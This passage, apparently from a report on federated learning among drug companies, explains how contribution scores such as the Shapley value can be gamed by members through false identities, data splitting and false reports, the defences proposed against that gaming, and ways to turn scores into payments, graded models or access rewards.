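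Giving up secure aggregation would not fully solve this. The server could then rebuild every coalition's model and send it to each member for testing, but a model built from one company's update alone would reveal that update to the others. Secure hardware could hold the updates and the test data together and release only the scores, if all the members trusted it.

Otherwise the consortium needs test data that nobody minds sharing. Public data is the easiest to obtain, but AISB's results showed that a model's accuracy on a public benchmark can be more than twice its accuracy on companies' own structures. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues suggest that participants could generate artificial test data resembling their own. This is easier with images than with drugs, because a generator can produce a picture of a skin cancer with its label attached, but an invented molecule has no measured result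 until a laboratory makes and tests it. The members could also pay a contract laboratory to measure new molecules, which would cost more but reveal none of their existing data.

The test set has to be large as well as representative. Suppose adding B's data improves accuracy by 3 percentage points on a test set of 1,000 molecules, and only one of the two models, with or without B's data, is right on 10% of them. The standard error is then about 1 percentage point, a third of the improvement. A larger test set would reduce the error, but the model can't learn from the private molecules that companies hold back for testing.

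### Estimates made before training

A consortium can avoid needing a test set by comparing the members' data before training starts. Apheris' *Beyond the data-volume assumption* argues that companies should look for data that complements their own, and cites a study that combined Merck's internal measurements with public data from Biogen. Merck's largest datasets covered how liver enzymes break down drugs, and there the public data brought no improvement and sometimes made predictions slightly worse. It helped most with a test of how drugs cross cell membranes, where Merck had few results and the public data covered new chemistry. Apheris sells this kind of collaboration, but the result implies that some companies would gain little from joining.

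This overlap is hard to measure without showing anyone the molecules. *Insights into the Unknown* (Bujotzek, Trautmann and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apheris, tested three methods of clustering molecules held by separate companies. In the simplest, each company groups its molecules around a set of centre points and sends the server only the adjusted centres and the number of molecules in each group. The server averages the centres, giving more weight to larger groups, and returns them for another round. The second method first compresses the molecules' fingerprints. The third groups molecules that match at the most informative fingerprint positions, much as MELLODDY's hashing rule did.

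To judge the clusters, the team looked at scaffolds, the ring systems and links that form a molecule's core. A scaffold scores 1 if all its molecules fall in one cluster and 0 if they are scattered over every cluster:

score(s) = log(number of clusters / number of clusters containing s) / log(number of clusters)

The overall figure, SF-ICF, is the average of this score over all molecules. With four clusters, a scaffold found in two of them scores log 2 / log 4 = 0.5. If 60 of 100 molecules have scaffolds confined to one cluster and 40 have scaffolds spread over two, SF-ICF is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

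Bujotzek and colleagues divided about 121,000 entries from eight public datasets among five or ten simulated companies. The two methods based on centre points produced clusters that matched the scaffolds most closely. The hashing method scored best on two of the three purely geometric measures, but it split one company's 1,186 molecules into 480 groups, more than sorting them by scaffold would have produced. The simplest method was hard to configure, since the best number of clusters was 5 for five companies and 500 for ten. It can also leak data, because the centre of a cluster with one molecule is essentially that molecule's fingerprint, and the smallest cluster at one company held only one. Secure aggregation could hide that centre from the server, which needs only the weighted sums.

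Before anyone pays for a training run, A, B and C could learn from such a map that B and C hold similar molecules, but not that B's data would add 3 points to A's. Bujotzek and colleagues judged only the clusters and did not train a model to test whether more diverse data improved its predictions. Apheris says it considers structural diversity when it evaluates contributions to its network for predicting how the body handles drugs. Using such a measure this way, to decide whom to invite and what data to ask for, is probably right. But it has a serious gap as a basis for payment, because the clustering uses only the molecules' structures, not the laboratory results. A company whose measurements were all wrong would get the same diversity figure as if they were all correct.

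## How contribution scores can be gamed, and the defences

A member that is paid according to its score can raise the score without contributing more. It can join under several names, use different data for training and for scoring, craft its model updates to score well, or misreport its results. The evidence for these attacks comes from calculations and simulations, mostly with public data. Members of the drug-industry pilots had little reason to try them, because their rewards did not depend on scores.

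### Copies and false identities

Suppose that C in the running example is a second identity of B, with a copy of B's data. When A and B each train under one name, the Shapley value gives A 5.50 points and B 3.50. When B also registers as C, its two identities get 1.83 points each, or 3.67 in total, and A's score falls to 5.33, even though the joint model is the same.

B gains because of the order of joining. Its data adds 4 points if it arrives before A and 3 if it arrives after. Only the first copy to arrive adds anything, and the more copies there are, the likelier it is that one of them comes before A. If B has m identities, A comes first in one of every m + 1 orders, so

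B's total = 4 − 1/(m + 1)

B earns 3.75 points with three identities, and the total approaches 4, the value of B's data on its own, as B adds more copies. If each point is worth €1 million, the second identity earns B about €167,000 and the third about €83,000.

B gains much more from copying if C is a real company with the same data as B. If B is honest, B and C score 1.83 points each. If B adds one false identity, three participants with identical data share 3.75 points, and B collects two of the three shares, or 2.50 points, a rise of 36%. C loses 0.58 points and A only 0.08, so most of the loss falls on the company whose data most resembles B's.

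The gain from copying depends on overlap. A's and B's data is worth 6 and 4 points separately but only 9 together. If it were worth 10 together, B's data would add 4 points in every order and copies would earn nothing extra. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) proves more generally that if data adds less to larger coalitions, and a copy adds nothing to a coalition that already has the original, copying once can never lower a company's total Shapley value.

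Other scores respond differently. The table gives B's total when A is the only other company:

| B's identities | Shapley | Banzhaf | Banzhaf, scaled to 9 points | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3 |
| 2 | 3.67 | 3.50 | 3.60 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 2.63 | 3.05 | 0 |

Han and colleagues show that a participant who copies their data once keeps the same total Banzhaf score, and that further copies reduce it. However, once a consortium scales the scores to divide money, copying once becomes profitable. Leave-one-out resists copying completely, but only because it pays nothing for duplicated data.

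### Splitting data without copying it

A company can also gain by dividing its data between two identities, if the parts are useful only together. Suppose a model gains 9 points if companies X and Y both take part and nothing if only one does, so each company gets 4.5 points. If X splits its data in two and the model needs both halves, there are three indispensable participants with 3 points each, and X collects 6. If X instead entered two identical copies of its data, its total would fall to 3, because either copy could replace the other and only Y would be indispensable.

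*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) uses a smaller version of this example to prove that no rule can both give every registered participant its exact Shapley value and make false identities unprofitable in all cases.

They also measured the gains in a simulation with eight suppliers, each with 60 records. A supplier that split its records among three identities received 1.60 times its honest score, averaged over 50 runs. Copying records as well raised this to 1.74 times.

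### Grouping similar records

Burnat and Davidson's defence scores groups of similar records instead of participants. Software links nearly identical records and treats each linked group as one player, and the participants who supplied the records share the group's score. In the simulation, copying yielded 0.96 times the honest score under this defence, down from 1.74, so it no longer gave an advantage. Plain splitting still yielded 1.61 times the honest score, because the parts of a dataset need not resemble one another. *FedMark-FM* (2026), a design for a market in data for adapting large AI models, also discounts redundant data as a group.

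Grouping requires someone to compare records across companies, which drug companies use federated learning to avoid. It also requires a threshold for what counts as similar, and the right one depends on the data. Burnat and Davidson found that small photographs needed a similarity threshold of 0.90 or higher, while news articles needed 0.90 or lower. A threshold that is too loose merges the records of unrelated suppliers. In one test, this made the attack more profitable, raising the return on splitting from 1.60 to 1.84.

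The members must also decide how to divide a group's score. Suppose B and C are both real members, and the software puts their data in one group worth 3.50 points. An equal split gives them 1.75 each. If B adds a false identity, it gets two of three equal shares, or 2.33 points. Dividing the score in proportion to the number of distinct records avoids this, but only if the consortium can establish who owns each record. Even without cheating, B and C together get 0.17 points less than under the ordinary Shapley value.

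### Checking who the members are

In Burnat and Davidson's tests, plain splitting was stopped only by knowing who was behind each identity. In an open online market, that means checking every seller's documents. It is much easier in a consortium of five or ten drug companies, because the members know one another and sign a contract. A false member would also have to do its share of the training and contribute its share of the budget, which averaged €1 million per company in MELLODDY. At €1 million per point, B's second identity would earn at most €667,000 in the examples above, so creating it probably wouldn't be worthwhile.

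The more realistic risk is that a company and its subsidiary join separately, or that one member buys another. Treating companies under common ownership as one member would deal with both.

Automatically detecting false participants is a poor substitute for checking identities. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) simulated hospitals training together while false participants tried to damage the model. One defence gave no weight to participants whose past updates were too alike. This worked even when 60% of the participants were false, but it failed once each false participant added its own random noise to its updates, because their updates then resembled one another less than the honest hospitals' did. The study's solution is to verify identities before anyone joins, but this does not stop a genuine member from misbehaving.

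### Different data for training and for scoring

Many scoring methods train extra models on parts of the data after the joint model is finished. Each company runs its share of this training on its own premises, so nobody else can see which data it uses. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows how a company can exploit this.

They assume that each company has several datasets and that the consortium wants a score for each one. A project like AISB Bind might want this, since its members supply several types of data. A company's total Shapley value is then a weighted sum of the values of all the models:

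φ(i) = Σ β(i, S) · v(S)

Here S is a collection of datasets. The weight β(i, S) is positive if company i supplied a larger share of the datasets in S than of all the datasets, and negative if it supplied a smaller share.

Suppose companies X, Y and Z have four datasets each, so X supplies a third of the total. X benefits if a model trained on two of its datasets and one of Y's performs well, because X supplied two-thirds of that collection. X therefore secretly trains that model on all four of its datasets. If a model is trained on one of X's datasets and three of Y's, X suffers if it performs well, because X supplied only a quarter of that collection. X therefore corrupts its data. This doesn't harm the joint model, which is already finished.

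Zheng and colleagues tested the attack with three simulated companies and 11 or 12 datasets. In one test, the companies held apartment rents from different regions. In another, they held different facts about the same bank customers, and in the last, different health information about different patients. Each of the 90 runs had one randomly chosen attacker. Its score changed as follows:

| Score | Rents | Bank customers | Health |
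|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | +139% | +106% | +210% |
| Banzhaf | +348% | +81% | +262% |
| Truth-Shapley | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Because Shapley values add up to the joint model's value, the attacker's whole gain came from the other two companies. Their combined score fell by 53% to 106%, dropping below zero in the health test. The attacker's leave-one-out scores rose by an even larger percentage, over 500-fold in the rent test, but mainly because its honest scores were close to zero.

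The attack also misleads a consortium that uses scores to choose data. A model trained on the two highest-scoring rent datasets was 89.9% accurate when everyone was honest, but 83.5% after an attack on the Shapley value.

### Truth-Shapley

Truth-Shapley, Zheng and colleagues' solution, first scores each company using only models trained on all of that company's data or none of it, then divides the score among the company's datasets. Every model that includes a company's data has a positive weight in the company's total score, so the company has no reason to make any of them worse. It can still distort how the score is divided among its own datasets, but not the total.

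A consortium that scores only whole companies, as in the A, B, C example, already has this protection, because Truth-Shapley's first stage is then the ordinary Shapley value. The attack matters only when members want separate scores for their datasets.

Truth-Shapley also needs fewer models than scoring all the datasets separately. Three companies with four datasets each would need 175 models instead of 4,095, but 175 is still far too many for a large protein model. Truth-Shapley also satisfies only a weaker form of symmetry, so two equally useful datasets can get different scores if they belong to different companies.

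The method assumes that a company cannot do better than using its full dataset honestly. This assumption fails if a company trains the joint model on ordinary data and saves its best data for the scoring runs. If A did this and raised the value of its solo model from 6 points to 7, its Shapley value would rise from 5.33 to 5.67 while the joint model stayed the same.

An audit might catch such a switch. If a company had altered 10% of its records, a random sample of 30 would include at least one altered record about 96% of the time. But the auditor would have to see private records and repeat laboratory tests to check the original measurements. The auditor would also need proof that the company used the same records in every run, which secure hardware could provide.

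Rebuilding models from stored updates, as GTG-Shapley does, avoids the attack because it requires no separate scoring runs. But each company still controls its own update.

### Updates designed to change scores

The first attack of this kind was ACE, published in 2024. As Pejo and colleagues describe it, the attacker predicts what the next joint model will look like and sends an update to match. If the scoring method rewards updates that point in the same direction as the joint one, the attacker gets a high score without training on good data. Pejo and colleagues asked whether scores based on added value, such as GTG-Shapley and leave-one-out, were also vulnerable.

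The study simulated five participants, one of them dishonest. The attacker knew the server's test data and could see everyone else's updates before sending its own. The study introduced two attacks and repeated each experiment ten times.

In the first attack, the attacker adjusts its update to maximise its own score on the test data. In an experiment with census records, the attacker's average leave-one-out score roughly tripled in the third round of training when all participants held similar data, and its average GTG-Shapley score doubled. When the data was uneven, the leave-one-out score again tripled and the GTG-Shapley score rose by 58%. Results varied widely between repetitions, but the increases were statistically significant in nearly every case.

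This attack also tends to improve the joint model, because the scores reward updates that improve it. Pejo and colleagues therefore question whether it is an attack, and argue that the attacker deserves its higher score by the measure everyone agreed on.

That is too generous if the improvement is limited to the test data. The attacker is in effect training on the test, so the model may learn the answers to those particular cases without getting better at anything else. A second test set that no member has seen would show whether this has happened. If the model also improves on that set, the consortium has gained something worth paying for. However, the members must give up more data for testing and trust somebody to keep it secret. This is hardest when members run the tests themselves, as they do with secure aggregation.

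In the second attack, the attacker tries to lower a rival's score while limiting the damage to the joint model. The attack needed only 1% to 3% of the test data. It worked best when participants held different kinds of data, since a company with unusual data is easier to single out. Drug companies with different specialities may therefore be more exposed than similar ones. But the attacker's own score fell by more than the target's in every case, so the attack makes sense only for a company that cares more about hurting a competitor than about its own payment.

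It is also easy to notice by monitoring the joint model's performance, because errors grew sharply when the attacker repeated the attack over many rounds. The first attack is harder to detect because most defences screen for harmful updates, and its updates look helpful.

Both attacks rely on seeing the other participants' updates first. A member could see them if it ran the server or intercepted them in transit. Secure aggregation would prevent this, but it also rules out most scoring methods.

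### How the averaging rule changes scores

Contribution scores can change with the server's averaging rule even when nobody manipulates them, as Geimer and colleagues also found. Pejo and colleagues compared five averaging rules on small photographs, using GTG-Shapley and ADP, a score that measures how closely each update's direction matches that of the joint update.

In one test, the first participant's labels were all correct and the fifth's were completely random, with the others in between. Under plain averaging, ADP ranked the participants correctly, giving the first 21.5% of the total score and the fifth 17.3%. Under Krum, which is meant to protect the model by discarding unusual updates, the first participant's share fell to 18.8% and the fifth's rose to 21.2%. If the consortium had paid by the Krum scores, it would have paid more for random labels than for correct ones.

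Under plain averaging, GTG-Shapley gave the participant with correct labels 20.3% and the one with random labels 18.9%, a smaller difference than the normal variation between runs. Most of the changes that Pejo and colleagues found in GTG-Shapley when they switched rules were also within that variation, so their evidence that the rule affects scores is much stronger for ADP. The more worrying result for GTG-Shapley is that a company with worthless labels could have been paid almost as much as everyone else.

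The members can prevent a dispute by fixing the averaging rule and the scoring method together in advance, but the server then can't switch to a more protective rule during training without changing what the scores mean.

### False reports

When scores rely on members' own reports, a member can cheat more simply, by lying. Under Fair-Private, B can raise its payment from 1.89 points to 3.13 by claiming that its solo model gained 8 points instead of 4. Everybody-Else leaves a member's own report out of that member's unscaled score, but the same lie would still raise B's payment from 2.70 to 3.05, because it lowers the other members' scores before the final scaling.

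Misreporting is a bigger problem in peer-to-peer training, which has no central server. Each participant trains a model, exchanges it with a few neighbours and averages what it receives. In *TRIP-Shapley* (Anada, Kaneko and colleagues, 2025), each participant scores itself and its neighbours in every round. A participant measures what a neighbour added by comparing that neighbour's model before and after the round's training. A coordinator collects the scores and traces how each contribution spreads through the network.

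This lets a participant lie in two ways. It can report an inflated score for itself or an accomplice, or it can send its neighbours a deliberately damaged "before" model so that its training seems to have achieved more than it did.

The defence against the first lie is to compare what several neighbours report about the same participant and correct any report that differs too much from the rest. To defend against the second, participants test each "before" model they receive and replace it with their own if theirs is more accurate.

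Anada and colleagues simulated both lies with 25 participants sharing a collection of small photographs. When everyone held similar data, the attackers inflated their combined score up to 4.02 times without the defences and up to 2.22 times with them, so cheating could still double a score. When the data was uneven, the inflation reached 158.9 times without the defences, and the defences again reduced it greatly. The team ran each experiment only once, so the exact figures may not be reliable.

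When attackers cooperated, the defences caught all of them but also flagged six or seven honest reports per round. When data was uneven, participants rejected 62.1% of the "before" models even though nobody was cheating, because an honest model trained on different data can be less accurate. The method also needs a coordinator that everyone trusts and an honest majority in every neighbourhood. Competing companies may not agree on such a coordinator, and if they do, they could probably let it run an ordinary server instead.

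### Paying for agreement

Peer prediction requires neither self-reported scores nor a trusted test set. Participants answer the same questions and earn rewards when their answers agree more often than they would by chance. For example, they could predict whether each molecule on a public list is active, without anyone needing to know the correct answers.

*Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* uses a simple version of this rule. For each pair of participants, it does the following:

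1. It picks a question that both answered, and adds a point if they gave the same answer.
2. It picks two different questions, one answered by each participant, and subtracts a point if those answers happen to match.

The second step removes the reward for agreeing by chance or without effort. A participant that always answers "active" gains and loses points equally often, so it averages zero. Suppose half the molecules are active, and X and Y are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Their answers to unrelated questions match 50% of the time, so honest work earns 0.18 points per question on average.

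An older method, correlated agreement, identifies which pairs of answers tend to occur together and rewards them. A participant can therefore invert every answer and still get the full reward. If Y says "inactive" whenever X says "active", the method counts that pair as evidence of good information. The newer rule rewards only identical answers, so in the example above inverted answers earn −0.18 points per question against an honest partner.

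The rule works only if most participants are honest. If most inverted their answers, the honest ones would lose points, and nobody could tell which group was right without outside evidence. In a consortium of five, honesty would remain profitable if two companies colluded, but the rule could not stop three from colluding.

A second version of the rule needs no public questions. It treats each parameter of the model as a question and each company's update as its answer, "up" or "down". In tests on fine-tuning language models for general, financial, medical and coding tasks, honest updates earned the most, free riders earned about zero, and inverted updates earned strongly negative rewards. In a test on 672 photographs from a working circuit-board inspection line, the method also gave a lower reward to a participant with poor data. It takes little computing because the server only compares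 signs, but the server has to see the sign of every change each company makes, which conflicts with secure aggregation. The version with public questions suits a project like FLuID better, because companies there already share predictions for public molecules.

The main objection to peer prediction is that it rewards agreement, which is not the same as value. B and C have similar data, so they would probably agree with each other more often than with A, and A could earn the least even though its data adds the most. Companies that learned from the same public data may also make the same mistakes and earn points for them. In a test on handwritten digits, the rewards were closer to exact Shapley values than those of the older method, but every participant was learning to recognise the same ten digits. Peer prediction is therefore better suited to checking that members did the work than to deciding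 how much to pay them.

It also depends on verified identities. Two copies of the same company always agree, so in the example they would earn 0.50 points per question when paired with each other, almost three times as much as two honest companies.

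## Turning contributions into rewards

A contribution score still has to be converted into a fair payment. In the running example, A's Shapley value is 5.33 points, but it could gain 6 alone, so A would have no reason to join if that score were its whole reward.

The Shapley value divides a fixed total among the companies. This suits income from selling the model, because each euro can go to only one member. But every member can use the whole model. A, B and C each end up with a model worth 9 points, and each company cares how much better that is than the model it could have trained alone. A gains 3 points, while B and C gain 5 each. A contributes the most but gains the least, because it could already train a better model alone than B or C could.

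### The cost of helping rivals

Suppose the three companies also compete, so each loses 0.4 points for every point a rival gains, perhaps because the rival gets a similar drug to patients sooner.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of own model | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Value of joint model | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Gain | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Loss from rivals' gains | 4 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Net result | −1 | +1.8 | +1.8 |

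A stays out unless B and C pay it at least 1 point. B and C gain nothing without A because their data overlaps, so together they could pay A up to 3.6 points and be no worse off.

Payments cannot make every consortium viable. For each point that one company gains, the other two lose 0.4 points each, so the net gain is 0.2 points. This reduces the total gain from 13 points to 2.6. If the other two each lost 0.5 points instead, there would be no net gain to share, and if they each lost less than 0.3, A would join without payment.

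All this assumes that a point of accuracy is worth the same to each company. If A ran twice as many drug projects, so that each point was worth twice as much to it, A would come out 2 points ahead without any payment, and B and C would each still be 0.6 points ahead.

A could also train with B alone. The model would be just as good without C's data, and A would finish 1 point ahead because only one rival would improve. B would finish 3.8 points ahead and C 3.2 behind. A can therefore demand a payment of 2 points, not 1, before it agrees to admit both. C has good reason to pay for its place, since joining would improve its result by 5 points while lowering A's and B's by 2 points each.

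*Cooperate to Compete* (Nguyen, Huynh and Pham, 2026) reviews some proposals that go further and match partners so that no company helps its own competitors. In the drug industry, that would rule out most of the partners with useful data.

### Cash between members

B and C could negotiate a payment to A. If the members prefer a formula, they could each pay the same fee, f, and divide the proceeds in proportion to their Shapley values. A would get back 3f × 5.33/9 = 1.78f, for a net gain of 0.78f, and B and C would each pay a net 0.39f. A would join if the fee were at least 1.29 points, and B and C would agree to a fee of up to 4.63 points.

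The fee matters more here than the scoring method. At the lowest fee, B and C keep the whole joint benefit of 2.6 points, and at the highest, A gets all of it. Leave-one-out scoring would give A all the proceeds, but fees between 0.5 and 1.8 points would then produce the same range of final payments. The choice of method would matter more if B and C differed, because it would determine how they split the payment.

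Members can tie their shares of the running costs to their contributions in the same way. Tsoy and Konstantinov mention two ways of splitting training costs, equally or by dataset size. Splitting by size charges the most to the company with the most data, which may already be reluctant to join. If X has 300 records and Y has 100, X would pay three-quarters of the cost.

Nguyen and colleagues propose CoCoGen+, a system of payments between pairs of companies. They consider companies that can generate artificial data to fill gaps in their own, which takes computing time and also helps their rivals. Within each pair, the company with the higher estimated error on its own data pays the other, at a rate the consortium chooses. The payments add up to zero if the companies in each pair face equally strong competition from each other.

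In simulations with three image collections, Nguyen and colleagues found that stronger competition made companies generate less data and reduced their combined benefit, while a higher payment rate increased both. Low error is a doubtful sign of a useful contribution. A company might predict its own results well because all its molecules are alike, and the others would then probably learn little from its data.

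### Income from outsiders

If the consortium sells its model or predictions, Shapley values are a reasonable way to divide the income. A would get 59%, so at €1 million per point, sales of about €1.69 million would make up for the point A loses by joining.

The customer should not be a competitor, though. A fourth drug company with no useful data of its own would gain 9 points from the model, so it would pay at most 9. If it competed as closely as the others, its gain would take 3.6 points from each of A, B and C, or 10.8 in total, so they would lose money at any price it would pay. A university or a company in another market would be a safer customer.

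Sales may also come years later or never, as with the paid service that MELLODDY planned. A share of uncertain future income is therefore a weak incentive for a company that expects to lose from the start.

### Credit

Credit is another reward that members can share without using it up. A consortium can name contributors as authors of its papers or keep a record of what each one supplied. Authorship matters to universities and technology firms, and one gain Owkin counted from MELLODDY was proof that its technology worked. But credit does little for a company like A, whose problem is stronger rivals.

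A public record could do harm by letting competitors infer where each company's data is strong. MELLODDY hid its members' assays for a similar reason. A confidential record is more useful, since members may need it to divide the income from a later sale.

### Weaker models for smaller contributors

Instead of paying A, the consortium could give B and C a less accurate model. Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards*, argue for rewards of this kind in settings such as hospitals, where participants mainly want a better model, may have valuable data but little money, and have no obvious source of income to share. They set the value of company i's model at

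r(i) = (φ(i) / φ*)^ρ · v(N)

where φ(i) is the company's Shapley value, φ* is the highest Shapley value in the group and v(N) is the value of the full joint model. The members choose ρ, a number from 0 to 1. The top contributor always gets the full model. At ρ = 0 everyone else does too, and at ρ = 1 the value of each model is strictly proportional to the company's score.

Strict proportion fails in the running example. B's model would be worth 9 × 1.83/5.33 = 3.09 points, less than the 4 that B can achieve alone. Sim and colleagues give a similar example with two parties, and their solution is to lower ρ. The table shows the effect for A, B and C, including the cost of rivalry:

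| ρ | Value of B's and C's models | Net result for A | Net result for B and C, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 4.00 | +3.00 | −1.20 |
| 0.5 | 5.28 | +1.98 | −0.43 |
| 0.25 | 6.89 | +0.69 | +0.53 |
| 0 | 9.00 | −1.00 | +1.80 |

All three companies benefit only if ρ is between about 0.14 and 0.38. Sim and colleagues' condition for participation is that no company gets a worse model than it could train alone. That condition would allow any ρ up to 0.76 because it leaves out the harm from stronger rivals.

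Grading also wastes part of the benefit. At ρ = 0.25, the three net results add up to 1.76 points, compared with 2.6 when everyone gets the full model and B and C pay A. Cash is therefore better for companies that can afford it, such as large drug companies.

Sim and colleagues weaken a recipient's model by adding random noise to the other parties' results before training, while leaving the recipient's own results unchanged. With no noise, the recipient gets the full model, and with unlimited noise, it learns nothing from the others. Noise controls the model's quality imprecisely, and on two of the datasets they used, about 15% of the models given as rewards predicted worse than the recipient's own model would have.

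The method also needs a trusted organisation to hold everyone's data, which drug companies have generally refused to accept. The consortium would have to stop A from passing its better copy to B. If the model predicted toxic side effects, deliberately making some members' versions less accurate would be hard to defend.

Several later proposals change how the score is calculated. *SI-ChainFL* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a system for forecasting passenger numbers on China's high-speed railways, bases access to the shared model on a Shapley score that also gives credit for rare events and up-to-date data. *Incentives in Private Collaborative Machine Learning* (2024) lets participants protect their data to different degrees. When one participant weakened its privacy guarantee, its Shapley value rose and the others' fell, so under rewards based on these scores, participants give up some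 reward for stronger privacy.

In *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning*, Filter, Möller and Özçep (2025) replace the absolute improvements in the Shapley value with proportional ones. They argue that raising a weak model's accuracy from 10% to 20% should count for more than raising a strong one's from 90% to 92%, and that the ordinary Shapley value gives the second improvement more credit. The claim about the ordinary Shapley value is a slip, because it uses absolute improvements and 10 points is more than 2.

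Their version can also penalize overlapping data much more heavily. In the running example, A's score rises from about three times B's to ten times, partly because a company gets no credit for the orders in which it comes first. Filter and colleagues acknowledge that their method has the same conflict between fairness and participation as the original.

### Grading by market position

The contract that Colin-Mourre and colleagues prefer gives every company the same proportional increase in profit. In their market model, a company's profit is its market share multiplied by the precision of its AI model, which is the probability that a customer accepts the company's offer. If every company's precision rises by the same percentage, no company loses customers to another member.

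Trained alone, A's model is 76% accurate and B's and C's are each 74% accurate, while the joint model is 79% accurate. If accuracy stands in for precision, A would get the full joint model and B and C would get versions with 76.9% accuracy, a relative improvement of 3.9% for all three. Even with the rivalry cost of 0.4, which comes from a different market model, A would gain a net 0.66 points and B and C would each gain 0.55.

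Colin-Mourre and colleagues tested the contract on hotel bookings from Expedia, using models that predicted which of 100 types of hotel a customer would book. They divided 20,000 records among two to ten imaginary companies. Calculated profits rose by 8% to 68%, with the largest gains when the task was hard and the companies were of similar size.

They also checked whether a company could benefit by hiding some of its data. They proved that it cannot if each extra record improves precision by less than the one before, but this condition did not always hold for the hotel models. Even so, hiding data never raised a company's profit by more than 0.04% when the others were honest, or by more than 1.4% when two companies hid data.

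This is encouraging, but the contract relies on a central pool from which companies receive measured amounts of raw data. A company cannot claim more records than it has because it must hand over the records it claims. Federated training would need another way to verify those claims.

### More access for more data

Rewards also affect how much data companies produce in the first place. Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, assume that every record costs its producer something and that a company stops collecting when the next record costs more than the improvement it brings. Suppose a model trained on m records has an accuracy of

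0.95 − 2/√m

and producing 10,000 records costs as much as 1 percentage point of accuracy is worth. Each of three identical companies working alone would collect 10,000 records and get a model with 93% accuracy.

If the three companies agree to give everyone the full model, they still collect only 10,000 records between them. Beyond that, another record is not worth its cost to any single company, even though it would help all three. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that when costs differ, only the company with the lowest cost contributes anything, which they call catastrophic free-riding.

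Their solution makes a company's model depend on how much data it supplies:

1. Up to the amount that the company would have collected anyway, it gets a model trained only on its own data.
2. Beyond that, each extra record earns an increase in accuracy worth slightly more than the record costs.
3. Once the promised accuracy reaches that of the full joint model, the company gets the full model.

In the example, each company would now collect about 22,300 records, giving nearly 67,000 in total and an accuracy of 94.2%. Every company gets the full model, so the consortium never has to carry out its threat to give free riders a worse one. But the companies are no better off than if they had worked alone, because each spends the equivalent of 1.2 points of accuracy on extra data to gain 1.2 points. All the benefit goes to the model's users. That may suit a government that wants safer self-driving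 cars (Karimireddy and colleagues' example), but it is not an attractive offer to a company.

The model assumes that all records are equally useful, that everyone knows what they cost, and that the companies don't compete. The prediction of a collapse also applies less well to data that already exists. Drug companies ran most of their experiments for their own projects, so sharing an old result only requires them to prepare it and accept the risk of disclosure. Free riding is a more serious threat when a consortium asks its members to run new experiments.

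*Paid with Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar result by setting contributions in advance. If the coordinator knows each company's costs, the contract that produces the most accurate model gives every company the best version and requires as much data as each is willing to supply in return. Companies with lower costs supply more data but still earn higher profits.

If only a company knows its costs, it may exaggerate them to get a smaller quota. To prevent this, the coordinator can offer a menu that pairs each contribution with a model quality, so that each company does best by choosing the option meant for its true costs. The coordinator cannot promise an exact accuracy because it depends on which options the other companies choose.

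Both papers therefore favour the same model for everyone when costs are known, but with an entry requirement that varies from company to company.

### Paying in data

Tsoy and Konstantinov also consider two competitors that bargain over how much data to share. They assume the companies choose the amounts that maximise the product of their gains, a standard model of bargaining. The smaller company always shares all its data, while the larger one may hold most of its data back.

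X has 300 records and Y has 100. If their products are close substitutes (γ = 0.8) and the learning task is the simplest one, Y shares all its records and X shares about 14. Both still gain, as long as the savings from better models are small compared with total costs. But full sharing with a cash payment from Y to X would produce about four times the combined benefit. As with weaker models, the companies protect X's position by giving up improvements that Y could have used.

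In simulations with three and four companies, the groups that agreed to share were smaller when the companies' products were more similar or the learning task was easier.

### Making honesty pay

Competitors may distort what they contribute, which is worse than withholding data. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2023) models companies that benefit when their own estimates are accurate and their rivals' are not. Each company sends a server a number, such as the average of its measurements, and the server returns the average of the numbers it receives. A company can add noise to its number and later subtract the effect from the result, so the noise harms only the others. Dorner and colleagues prove that without penalties, no stable outcome exists in which every company limits its distortion. Jaramillo Velez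 and colleagues, by contrast, assumed that participants train honestly.

The proposed remedy is a penalty that grows with the square of a company's distance from the average. Each company's net payment is its own penalty minus the average of the others' penalties, so the net payments always sum to zero. Suppose A sends 4 and B and C each send 1. The average is 2, and the squared distances are 4, 1 and 1. If the penalty is half the squared distance, A's penalty is 2 and the others' are 0.5 each. A therefore pays a net 1.5, and B and C receive 0.75 each.

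With N companies, honesty is stable if the multiplier (a half in this example) is more than 1/((N − 1)² − 1), which is a third for three companies and a fifteenth for five. Honest companies should pay nothing on average, but only if their data comes from broadly the same source. If A sent 4 because it had measured different molecules, it would still have to pay. The penalty would then take money from the company with the most distinctive data, even though the others may need to pay that company to join.

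Dorner and colleagues tested the penalties while training models to recognise handwriting and to classify the sentiment of tweets. A third of the participants could add noise, and the simulation rewarded them only for making the shared model worse. When the penalties were large enough, these participants did best by adding almost no noise. On the handwriting task, 90% of honest participants paid an average penalty of less than 0.006, while heavy noise would have raised the model's error by 0.042. However, the server had to see each participant's update, which secure aggregation prevents.

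In a version without payments, the server sends noisier results to companies whose numbers look suspicious. Dorner and colleagues later corrected their proof for this version after finding a gap while using a language model to translate their results into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The added noise deters distortion only if every company relies at least a little on the joint result. A company that ignores that result loses nothing when it becomes noisier, so it can distort its own number without limit.

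### Why companies may still choose equal access

Equal access works best among similar companies. Suppose each of three companies could gain 6 points alone and 9 by training together. If each again loses 0.4 points for every point a rival gains, joining would give each company 3 extra points and take away 2.4, leaving it 0.6 ahead. All three would join without payment under the same conditions that made A refuse. MELLODDY's and AISB's members were probably similar enough in size for a free exchange to look reasonable.

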